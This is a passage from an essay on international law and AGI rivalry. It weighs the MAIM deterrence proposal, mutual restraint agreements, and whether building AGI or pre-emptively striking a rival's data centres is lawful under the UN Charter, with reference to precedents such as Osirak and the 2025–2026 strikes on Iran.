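Rideout conflicts most directly with MAIM over whether to protect AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a hidden and heavily protected race for superintelligence would cause panic, so they want projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them so that nobody gains by attacking. The wiser approach depends largely on which danger one thinks is greater. Protection is better if it is a needless war over a technology that will spread slowly, but the ability to shut down a rival's project has more value if it is a sudden bid for dominance or a loss of control. A compromise would be to protect data centres while opening them to inspection. That would make sabotage harder without hiding recursive AI self-improvement, though it would require rivals to cooperate,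 which Rideout otherwise does not.

### Mutual restraint

If rivals agreed to hold back together, they would reduce both the danger of being attacked and the danger of losing control. Support for this has grown inside the industry. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control its speed. Having that capacity would not settle when, or whether, to slow the research.

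Shared danger gives rivals a clear reason for restraint. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that instability from AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research or autonomous military systems can quickly spread across borders. It wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks between China and the United States. In the model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, a large enough shared danger also removes the reason to accelerate.

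If the shared danger is smaller, each country will be tempted to cheat, and restraint depends on detecting violations. With the figures used earlier for that model and a shared loss of 1, a country gains 1 by secretly accelerating. Suppose it would lose 4 if caught, perhaps through lost trade or because its rival resumed the race. A 25% chance of detection then cancels the gain. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating. But if AGI is so close that cheating would gain a country 3, they have to catch three violations in four, so an agreement is easier to keep if states make it early.

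*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by the same authors as the report on automated research, recommends developing verification technology so that states that distrust each other can make agreements. It also favours diplomacy to keep cooperation possible, and resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. These measures complement each other because a resilient country would suffer less if the other side cheated, and could more safely accept imperfect inspections.

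The same paper also proposes extending America's lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. A longer lead would let American companies slow down for a while without falling behind. It would also make China more afraid of the shift in power that might follow, and Chinese leaders would be hard to persuade that the United States wanted the lead in order to be careful. CNAS expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and advises governments to manage both.

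Mutual restraint and the cooperative form of MAIM need many of the same tools, including observable thresholds and inspectors who can tell a recursion from ordinary work without learning commercial secrets. They differ mainly in how states respond to a violation. Under MAIM, states respond with escalating sabotage. Parties to a restraint agreement could first demand an explanation, then restrict trade in chips or resume their own research, and they could specify in a treaty whether anyone may use force. With those milder responses available, a false alarm would be much less likely to end in war.

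## Whether building AGI can itself be a threat or an armed attack

If Hendrycks and Khoja are legally correct that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", a rival could sabotage that bid in self-defence without breaking the UN Charter, provided the sabotage was necessary and proportionate.

The claim that building superintelligence is an "act of war" has to be restated in the UN Charter's terms, because the Charter's rules on force do not use that old diplomatic phrase. The claim rests on a prediction that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate or destroy its rivals. On this view, trying to build such a system is a hostile act, and the rivals may respond with force. The prediction is uncertain, since a large, well-hidden nuclear arsenal might survive. Even if it is correct, Article 51 allows self-defence only against an armed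 attack, so building the system would have to amount to an armed attack and not merely an unlawful threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja make this claim about superintelligence. If it fails there, it also fails for AGI, which would be less powerful.

### Why research is not a use of force

"Force" in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter means armed force. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that this requires a weapon and certain effects, most obviously physical harm to people or property. An AI system could be the weapon. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that the Charter's rules apply "regardless of the weapons employed". But training a model in Virginia does not damage people, buildings or computers in Beijing. The harm that rivals fear would come from what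 the model's owner did with it later.

AGI might do economic damage much sooner, for instance by ruining another country's software industry, but that would not be force either. *Threats of Armed Force and Contemporary International Law* (Roscini, 2007) notes that the states drafting the Charter in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures.

A military project is a harder case, but the Nicaragua judgment covers it fairly directly. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice considered it "irrelevant and inappropriate" to rule on this complaint. It held that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this principle applies to all states. If a state that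 has accepted no such rules may build any number of missiles, it is hard to see why it may not build a computer system that could design better ones.

The kind of government building the system does not matter either. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's leaders of setting up a communist dictatorship, and the Court replied that a state does not violate customary law by following a particular doctrine. It also refused to create a right to intervene against states for choosing a particular ideology or political system. A dictator's AGI research would not become a use of force even if another government sincerely believed that AGI would be safe in democratic hands and disastrous in a dictator's.

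In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice also found that a state does not need permission to have a weapon. It found that weapons become illegal when states prohibit them, and that states usually prohibit weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. States banned the development of biological weapons this way in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993, but they have concluded no such treaty on AGI. A party to the 1972 convention that used AGI to develop a biological weapon would breach the convention by developing the weapon, not by using AGI.

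### When readiness to use force becomes a threat

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, even if no force follows. The legal meaning of "threat" is narrower than the ordinary one, which would include a neighbour's growing army, but it is not very settled, and the Charter does not define it. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, tried for years to define a threat of aggression and in 1995 set the provision aside as too vague. According to Max Planck Law, the ban has "virtually never" featured in case law, apart from a dispute between Guyana and Suriname. In that case, an arbitral tribunal held that Surinamese naval vessels had threatened military action when they ordered an oil company to stop drilling in disputed waters and leave.

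Under the main test, set out in the 1996 opinion, a state may declare that it is ready to use force in certain circumstances only if using force in those circumstances would be lawful. A state may therefore warn that it will fight back if attacked, but it may not threaten force to take territory or to make another state follow or avoid "certain political or economic paths".

Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The International Court of Justice accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence depends on others believing in that readiness. But it held that the legality of this posture depends on the particular use the state has in mind, not on possession alone. The posture is unlawful if that use would be directed against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or if the use is meant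 as defence but would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

Roscini defines a threat of force as an explicit or implicit promise of future, unlawful armed force against one or more states, which the threatening state can choose whether to carry out. The promise must also reach its target, since a threat nobody knows about cannot intimidate anyone. Roscini thinks many definitions are mistaken in also requiring a demand, because a dictator who announced that he would annihilate a neighbour, without demanding anything, would surely be threatening it.

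An ordinary AGI project does not meet this definition, because a government that builds a capable system has not thereby promised any particular use of force against anyone. Company executives' statements about lasting advantages are not such a promise either, since they don't come from a government. Ministers and heads of state can reveal a government's intentions in the media, but a president who says that whoever wins AI wins has not promised to attack anyone. Context could change this. Roscini notes that even vague phrases such as "we have not ruled out anything" can amount to a threat if officials repeat them consistently. If a government made such remarks about its new AI system while demanding that a rival leave a disputed sea, the rival would have a much better case that it had been threatened.

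The definition also excludes loss of control, the other danger that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. A state that might lose control of its AGI by accident is not promising to use force, and the harm would not depend on its will. The law on threats is therefore poorly suited to reckless projects, even though they may be more dangerous than hostile ones.

The law on threats of force poses more difficulty for MAIM than for the project MAIM is meant to stop. A government that announces it will bomb a data centre if its rival starts an intelligence recursion is declaring its readiness to use force, in order to keep the rival from following a technological path. By the Court's test, the announcement is lawful only if the bombing would be. Hendrycks and Khoja can therefore justify even the threat only if building superintelligence counts as an armed attack. Spying and minor sabotage may not involve force,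 so a threat limited to them might not break Article 2(4). Max Planck Law observes that, in practice, states accept military threats and deterrence to some extent, and even regard them as helpful to diplomacy. A government that threatened data centres might face few consequences, but this would not make the threat lawful.

### Whether AGI changes the answer

In *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen discuss how the United States might lawfully impede China's AI programme. Their summary in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. The United States therefore cannot respond in self-defence.

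The conclusion is somewhat more credible because Corn and Jensen are not looking for reasons to restrain the United States. They accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, which some lawyers deny, and they think some forms of sabotage might be lawful on other grounds. They also find that in most cases China's research is not a prohibited intervention in American affairs, because intervention requires coercion. An unlawful intervention might have allowed the United States to take countermeasures.

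But their chapter is about a less dramatic technology. It discusses China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the advantage China gains from collecting vast amounts of data. It does not consider a system that might disarm a nuclear power, or an intelligence explosion that might leave its victim no time to react. Someone who expects either could reasonably say that the main facts have changed.

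The harm AGI might do does not seem enough to change the legal answer. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". It thought it had to take their unique characteristics into account, yet it applied the ordinary Charter rules and did not treat possession as an attack. AGI's destructive potential is more speculative than that of nuclear weapons. AGI would also have many peaceful uses, so possessing it is weaker evidence of hostile intent than possessing a warhead.

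One passage in the opinion might help Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. The Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's very survival was at stake. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence would destroy its state might invoke this passage. However, the passage concerns which weapons a state may use once it has a right of self-defence, not whether fear for its survival can create that right.

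A better argument is that if a finished system could disable a rival's defences within hours, the rival might have no later chance to protect itself. That is a reason to let states act before an attack happens, which is a question of imminence, but it doesn't show that an attack has already begun while engineers are still training the system.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as national security experts grasp the danger, much as nuclear deterrence became normal although it would have sounded absurd in 1930. Customary law can change, but alarm among experts is not enough to change it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice noted that the United States had made political complaints about Nicaragua's ideology and alliances, but had never offered them as a legal justification.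 The Court said it could not attribute to states legal views that they had not expressed. Governments would therefore have to claim a legal right to stop superintelligence projects by force, and other governments would have to accept the claim. The United States and China have little reason to do so while their own companies are building the most advanced systems, because each would be admitting that the other has a right to attack it.

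### Three projects compared

Suppose a company in one country is developing AGI to sell to hospitals, banks and software firms. Its government has helped with permits and electricity, and will probably buy the system for its armed forces. A rival government fears falling permanently behind. The project is still neither a use nor a threat of force, and certainly not an armed attack. The military's interest makes little difference, since a state may arm itself. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal trying German commanders saw "no evil inherent in a nation making itself militarily strong" without aggressive intent.

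Now suppose the government takes over the project and the president announces that, once the system works, the country will use it to find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. This is very probably an unlawful threat. The president has named a target and promised future force, and a disarming strike on a state that has attacked nobody would clearly be unlawful. Some lawyers might object that the president has made no demand, or that a system which doesn't yet exist can't support a credible threat. Roscini would reject the first objection, and does not think the threatened harm has to come soon. A promise to disable the rival's missiles only if the rival attacked first would instead be a warning of self-defence, and lawful if the response was necessary and proportionate.

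Even the unlawful version of the announcement, which breaches Article 2(4), is not an armed attack, so it does not by itself give the rival a right of self-defense under Article 51. The rival could protest, take the matter to the Security Council, or respond with measures that do not involve force. It would also have strong evidence of the project's purpose, which would matter if it later claimed that an attack was imminent.

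In a third case, the system is finished and its owner has used it to break into the rival's nuclear command network. The owner has now acted against the rival, and the legal answer depends on what the system did there rather than on how anyone built it. No court has ruled on such a case, so the answer has to come by analogy from the law on other cyber operations:

- If the system only copied information, the operation was espionage. Lawyers disagree about whether spying through foreign computers violates sovereignty, but it is not normally a use of force.
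- If it left dormant code that could later block launch orders, the intrusion might breach the rival's sovereignty. It could also become a threat of force if the owner let the rival know that the code was there and what it could do.
- If it disabled the network or altered the data that launch orders depend on, there is a good case that it used force. Buchan reports that a growing number of states treat cyber operations without physical effects as force when their effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack, and argues that impairing a network or changing its data can be enough.

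To also be an armed attack, an operation must be among the gravest uses of force in its scale and effects. Disabling a country's means of nuclear retaliation might kill nobody, but it would expose the whole population to a first strike. The government could argue strongly that this was an armed attack and not a mere frontier incident. In practice, the victim may not know whether the code it has found was planted to spy or to destroy, because the two kinds can look much alike. A government that found either in its command network during a crisis would probably assume the worst.

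### Whether the law should regulate preparation for war

In the second case, there would have been no threat if the president had kept secret the plan to disarm the rival, because the rival would not have known of it. Roscini would class the project as preparation for aggression instead. The same is true of secret military exercises, even though the target of a secret plan is in more danger than one that has been warned. The ban on threats therefore does little about the secret preparation that a government worried about AGI would fear most.

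Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, sees this gap as part of a larger one. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), he argues that international law concentrates on how wars start and how armies fight them, and largely neglects how states prepare for them. He divides preparation into developing and trading arms, placing forces or capabilities in advance, gathering intelligence, and training. Planting malware in an adversary's networks in peacetime is an example of placing capabilities in advance.

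Lubin writes about military AI, mainly about how choices made in peacetime can lead to unlawful killing later. He imagines a fleet of drones called Emberstrike, whose designers train it on battles in open countryside. When an army sends it into a crowded city, it misidentifies people repairing rooftop aerials as fighters. It produces so many alerts that the officers who must approve each strike can't check them and begin to approve too many strikes. Choices the engineers made years earlier made the officers' fatal decisions likely.

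Lubin finds some law on preparation, but little that would apply to those engineers. The Charter's rules on threats, intervention and sovereignty might apply to some preparations, but they remain underdeveloped. International criminal law covers the planning of aggression, but the threshold is very high, and neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict. Prosecutors have also rarely used international criminal law against companies, which is a serious limitation because companies are building AGI.

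Humanitarian law goes further, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare would be lawful to use. The protocol has 174 parties, but the United States, India, Iran and Israel are not among them, and only a few states have publicly said they carry out such reviews. It is also unclear whether the duty covers software that is not itself a weapon, so a general-purpose system that advises commanders and writes code might not be reviewed at all.

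Lubin proposes bringing into law an idea that moral philosophers call *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. He says states might need a new treaty in some areas, possibly including military AI. More often, he suggests, lawyers could interpret existing rules to apply earlier, while staying faithful to each treaty's text and purpose. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance, might require intelligence agencies to protect and verify the data they collect before a war. He leaves open what should count as preparation, who would monitor it, and how anyone could hold states and companies responsible for work they do in secret.

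Those open questions are harder for AGI than for drones. Emberstrike is plainly a weapon, and a reviewer could test it in a simulated city. The same AGI could design medicines and plan cyberattacks. If "preparation for war" included every system with military uses, the rules would cover most of the AI industry. But if it included only systems that a government had labelled as military, a state could avoid the rules by leaving the work to a private company. A narrower duty, such as testing any AI system before connecting it to weapons or command networks, would be more practical. This would address Lubin's worry about hidden design errors but would not stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage with a well-tested system.

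Filling the gap could also make war more likely. At present a state that attacks a rival's AI project can't easily claim to be enforcing the law, because the project probably breaks no rule. If some kinds of preparation became illegal, a government that wanted to attack could present itself as an enforcer. Britain did this with Iraq in 2003. The Security Council had required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, and the British government argued that Iraq's failure to comply had revived an earlier authorisation to use force. Many lawyers rejected this argument, but Britain could not have made it without the disarmament rules.

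This objection already has a legal answer, because a state's breach of a rule does not normally give other states a right to attack it. The United States had accused Nicaragua of violating human rights and breaking political promises. The International Court of Justice replied that where treaties protect human rights, the treaties' own monitoring arrangements apply, and that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for those rights. States could write rules on AGI in the same way, with inspections and reporting but no right to attack a violator. Supporters of stronger measures doubt that this would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow airstrikes as a last resort, on the ground that the agreement could not work without such a deterrent.

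## Whether a state may strike before a rival's AGI exists

Building AGI is not an armed attack, so a government that wanted to bomb a rival's project would have to show that the law allows it to act before an attack happens. Lawyers debated this question long before AI, in recent decades mostly over nuclear programmes. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began a much larger war against Iran in February 2026. No government has yet bombed another country to stop it from building AGI, so these cases apply only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because the attackers feared a weapon that their enemy did not yet have.

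### How early a state may act

The strictest reading of Article 51 allows a state to defend itself only once an armed attack has occurred. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell says that pre-emptive strikes are unlawful unless the Security Council authorises them. Naderi (2026) agrees, and fears that a unilateral right to pre-empt would gravely weaken the ban on force. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, said in 2005 that Article 51 was restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it.

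This reading fits the text and is easy to apply, but it seems to require a government to do nothing while an enemy fuels its missiles. Some supporters soften it by treating an attack as under way once the attacker has irrevocably set it in motion, for example when a fleet has sailed with orders to bomb a harbour.

Others allow a state to act first if an attack is imminent. They usually rely on letters that Britain and the United States exchanged about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in British-ruled Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard and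 claimed to have met it.

The *Caroline* letters are a weaker precedent than their fame suggests. The ship was supplying a rebellion that had already begun, and states in 1837 could still lawfully go to war for many reasons, so the letters can't show what the Charter allows. But many lawyers think the older customary right of self-defence survived the Charter. Karnavas, in *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, recalls that Judge Schwebel, dissenting in the Nicaragua case, denied that Article 51 had eliminated it. TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* also accepts the *Caroline* test, on the ground that waiting for a certain and immediate attack could be "strategic suicide".

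In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General took the same position. It accepted that a threatened state may act if an attack is imminent, no other means would prevent it and the response is proportionate. It said a government that feared a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The United States, Britain and Australia accept self-defence against imminent attacks.

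Those three governments have also used a looser idea of imminence. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published principles on self-defence against armed groups such as terrorists. He judged imminence by several factors together, including the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and whether there would be another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. According to the passage quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, a state need not know where an attack will happen or what form it will take, as long as it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for thinking one is imminent.

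The American lawyer Michael Schmitt describes a similar idea as the "last window of opportunity". In his view, a state may act even if the attack is still weeks away, provided that its enemy is clearly committed to attacking and the state would lose its chance of an effective defence by waiting.

Critics objected that Bethlehem drew his principles from what a few powerful governments said in speeches and in private, which gave weaker states little say in the law. His principles are also harder to apply to a laboratory than to a terrorist group. If a group has bombed a country repeatedly, that is good evidence that it means to do so again, but an AI company's record of building better models is not evidence of whether its government plans an attack.

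The US National Security Strategy of 2002, issued after the 11 September attacks, went further. It argued for adapting the concept of imminent threat to modern enemies and for acting even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. This came close to a right of preventive attack, and few states have endorsed it. The High-level Panel answered that allowing one state to act this way would mean allowing all states to. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argues in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the United States itself never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory. When it invaded Iraq in 2003, it relied on earlier Security Council resolutions.

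### Attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence because Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons. It said it had to act before the reactor started running, since bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over the city. Israel was making a last-window argument decades before Bethlehem's principles.

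The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Finucane's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026) quotes the American view at the time. The United States saw no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and it held that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. On that reasoning, a superintelligent system's capacity to destroy a rival would not justify bombing the laboratory building it.

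Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, voted for the resolution on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. If that was Israel's only mistake, failed negotiations over a rival's AI project might help justify a strike, but they would make no difference if capacity can never justify an attack. The resolution also doesn't settle whether a state must wait for an actual attack, because Israel's raid failed both the *Caroline* test and the stricter test that requires one.

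In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied that it was a reactor and protested mainly about the violation of its airspace. Few other governments objected, and the UN Security Council took no action. Their silence is weak evidence that they accepted preventive strikes, because Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018 and offered the Council no justification, so other states had no legal claim to accept or reject.

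### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) justified the American strikes as collective self-defence of Israel. The stated aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". The United States relied on Iran's past attacks, including hundreds of missiles fired at Israel in 2024, and on Iran's alleged refusal to negotiate in good faith. It did not claim that Iran was about to launch a nuclear attack.

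Some lawyers thought Israel's attack on Iran could be justified. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* found that an Iranian attack was imminent, partly because Israel had cited intelligence that Iran was planning one. The article in JUSTICE found that Israel would have been justified if it had applied Bethlehem's principles. But experts quoted by the International Bar Association saw "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack on Israel or the United States.

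Many governments condemned the Israeli strikes. According to a petition by legal scholars on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the 57 members of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation called the attack a "flagrant violation" of the Charter. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China and Russia, also condemned it. Iran told the Security Council that it would exercise its own right of self-defence until the aggression ended.

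Britain avoided saying whether the American strikes on Iran were lawful. Its representative called Iran's nuclear programme a serious threat, said that the United States had acted to alleviate it, and noted that Britain had taken no part. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor who quotes the statement in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), accuses Britain of trying to have it both ways.

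### The war that began in February 2026

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) reports that the attackers made nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's Supreme Leader and many of its senior commanders. Iran and the United States had finished a third round of indirect talks and were preparing for more in Vienna, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*.

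*The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that both attackers sent the Council letters invoking Article 51. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) said the United States was protecting its forces, its allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It described the operation as the latest stage of a conflict already under way, and argued that any analysis of imminence had to account for decades of Iranian conduct. In April, the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) dropped imminence as a justification. It argued that the war with Iran had never ended, so the United States did not have to show again that an attack was imminent, or that each new use of force was necessary and proportionate.

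Finucane finds this unpersuasive. President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the fighting in June 2025, and in October the State Department had listed the conflict among those he had ended. More fundamentally, the department was mixing humanitarian law with the law on resorting to force. Under humanitarian law, an armed conflict can exist after one state captures a single enemy soldier, and it would be absurd if that freed both sides from the limits on resorting to force. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, yet Russia's full-scale invasion was still illegal. The department also relied on a 2016 speech by a former legal adviser, but the speech was only about imminence as it applies to armed groups.

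The ongoing-conflict theory would be dangerous for AI rivals if other states accepted it. A state that followed MAIM's policy of escalating in small steps could claim that an early clash had started an armed conflict, and then bomb data centres a year later without having to show that an attack was imminent.

Khachatryan holds that Iran's first response, against Israeli military sites and American forces in the region, was lawful self-defence. He finds Iran's later attacks on a gas complex and a hotel in the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi pipeline and facilities in Kuwait indefensible because those states had not attacked Iran. By the same reasoning, if a government bombed a rival's AI project, and the raid was unlawful and grave enough to be an armed attack, the rival would have a right to strike back, but only at the attacker and only as far as its defence required.

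On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It demanded that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours and Jordan, but did not mention the strikes that had started the war. Khachatryan attributes the omission to the American veto. Both leading AI powers have a veto, so neither could expect the Council to take over its defence if the other attacked its AI project.

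### "Double pre-emption"

In March the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, gave a different reason for the attack. He said the United States knew that Israel was about to strike Iran and that Iran would "immediately come after us" in response. On this account, the United States was pre-empting Iran's retaliation for an Israeli strike. The law professor Eliav Lieblich calls this "double preemption" in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security, 2026).

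An ordinary pre-emptive attack depends on a prediction about one state, but the American argument for attacking Iran depended on predictions about two. It assumed that Israel would attack Iran and that Iran would respond by attacking American bases. If each prediction had been 80% likely to come true, the chance of an Iranian attack on Americans would have been only 64%. Lieblich thinks this extra uncertainty is reason enough to doubt that the law should recognise the argument.

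He finds a more serious problem with the American role. A state that had no part in its friend's attack might have some claim to protect itself from the retaliation, at least if that attack was lawful. But the United States had planned the operation with Israel for months and supplied intelligence for it. It could have removed the danger by not taking part and by pressing Israel to stop, so its own attack was unnecessary. Rubio later backed away from the argument.

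The same argument could easily arise in a dispute over AI. Suppose an American ally planned to sabotage a Chinese data centre, and American officials expected China to retaliate against American data centres. If the United States had helped to plan the sabotage, it could not use the expected retaliation to justify bombing China first, and would have to try to stop its ally instead.

### Whether the rule has changed

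A powerful state can break a rule without changing it. Corten and Koutroulis (2023) examined whether Russia had changed the rule or only broken it by invading Ukraine. They used the method of the Nicaragua judgment, which is to identify the legal justification the state gave and then look at how other states reacted to it.

The Iran strikes do little to establish a right of preventive attack, because the attackers did not openly claim one. They said they were defending themselves in a conflict that had already begun, and the State Department wrote that it "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Some of the attackers' defenders went further. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran (2026)*, for instance, discusses anticipatory self-defence as a ground for the operations, but commentators can't change customary international law on a government's behalf.

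Canada and Australia supported the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", which comes close to endorsing a preventive aim. Germany's chancellor said this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy denied that the attack was legal, and France criticised it. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. In the Security Council, Colombia's representative warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence.

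In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen collect many of these statements and see a return of the idea, which governments used over Kosovo in 1999, that an attack can be illegal but legitimate. Belgium's foreign minister gave the clearest example when he said that the operation did not comply with the law but was justified for the sake of global security. In saying this, he accepted that the rule still exists. The reply to Shany and Cohen, Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), calls the war a clear violation of Article 2(4) and says that experts broadly agree.

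This is good evidence that states broke the rule, but not that they replaced it. Most governments that supported the strikes defended their goal without arguing that they were legal. But the rule has become less of a deterrent. In 1981 the United States joined the UN Security Council's unanimous condemnation of Israel's raid on one reactor, while in 2026 the Council condemned only the country that had been bombed first. ECFR's *War over law* describes European leaders losing faith in a principle they used to regard as fundamental. Khachatryan thinks that international law can survive states breaking it, but not states redefining self-defence to mean whatever their grievances seem to justify.

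### The "very survival" of a state

Shany and Cohen also suspect that some governments are reviving the right of self-preservation, which states claimed in the nineteenth century to justify preventive attacks and interventions in neighbouring countries. The UN Charter was meant to replace that right with a narrower right of self-defence and a Security Council that would deal with distant dangers. Shany and Cohen find a trace of the older right in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. They regard reviving the right as highly problematic because any state could abuse it.

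In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the president's casting vote decided it. Lawyers have puzzled over the passage ever since. The Lieber Institute's *The Myth of Jus ad Bellum–Jus in Bello Purity* cites the opinion as evidence that the law does not completely separate the right to use force from the rules on how to fight.

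Even on a generous reading, the passage does little to justify bombing an AI laboratory. The Court declined to answer a question, so it granted no right. Just before the passage, it also tied the right to survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51". A threat to a state's survival may therefore make more force proportionate, but the state must still face an armed attack or, on the broader view, an imminent one.

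Governments also use the word "existential" loosely. A country could lose its leading industries or its influence abroad because of a rival's AGI and still survive as a state. The passage could matter only if the rival's system threatened something like conquest or the destruction of the country's population.

### Four months' warning

Suppose a country's intelligence service reports with 70% confidence that a rival will have superintelligence in four months. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The rival has made no threats, and a private company is building the system with its government's support. The president asks whether the country may bomb the data centres.

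The first difficulty is identifying an imminent attack. The 70% is the chance that the system will exist, not that anybody will attack with it. If analysts put the chance of an attack at 20% once the system exists, the overall probability of an attack is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. No attack is about to happen, though a sensible president would worry a great deal about a 14% chance of catastrophe. The analysts also can't say whether an attack would come through computer networks, new weapons or something nobody has thought of.

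It is equally unclear who the attacker would be. The company is building the system, and its government may not have decided what to do with the technology. If the president mainly fears that the company will lose control of the system, no state is planning an attack.

D'Alessandra (2026) stresses in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that the state using force has to justify it. A threat justifies force only if it is imminent, and a forecast of technical progress does not show that. The state would need signs that its rival had decided to attack, such as military orders, a list of targets, or destructive code that the rival had placed in the state's nuclear command network and was preparing to use.

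Four months also leave time for alternatives. The government could demand inspections, offer to pause its own most advanced project in return, restrict the supply of chips, and protect its networks and nuclear forces. It could also go to the Security Council, at least if the rival had no veto. The law does not require a state to persist with measures that are plainly useless, but a government can't meet the requirement of necessity by walking away from talks. In Finucane's view, the United States could not credibly claim to have exhausted diplomacy with Iran in 2026, because Omani mediators expected technical discussions the following week.

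Proportionality is hard to judge when nobody knows what the rival's attack would look like. A narrow use of force, such as cutting the power to one data centre for long enough to arrange an inspection, would be the easiest to defend. Bombing every large data centre in the country would also disable the hospitals and banks that rely on them, and might start a nuclear war. But a narrow strike might only move the project elsewhere. After the strikes of June 2025, President Trump said that Iran's nuclear facilities had been "obliterated", and eight months later his government cited Iran's efforts to rebuild the programme to justify another attack. A government that bombs a rival's AI project should expect to have to decide whether to strike again within a year or so.

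| Test | What it requires | Result in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attack | An armed attack has happened or begun | Fails |
| Imminence | An attack is about to happen and nothing else can stop it | Fails, because no attack is in sight and other measures remain |
| Last window | The enemy is committed to attacking and waiting would make defence impossible | Fails, because nothing shows a commitment to attack |
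| Preventive force | A grave danger may arise later | Probably passes, but few states accept this test as law |

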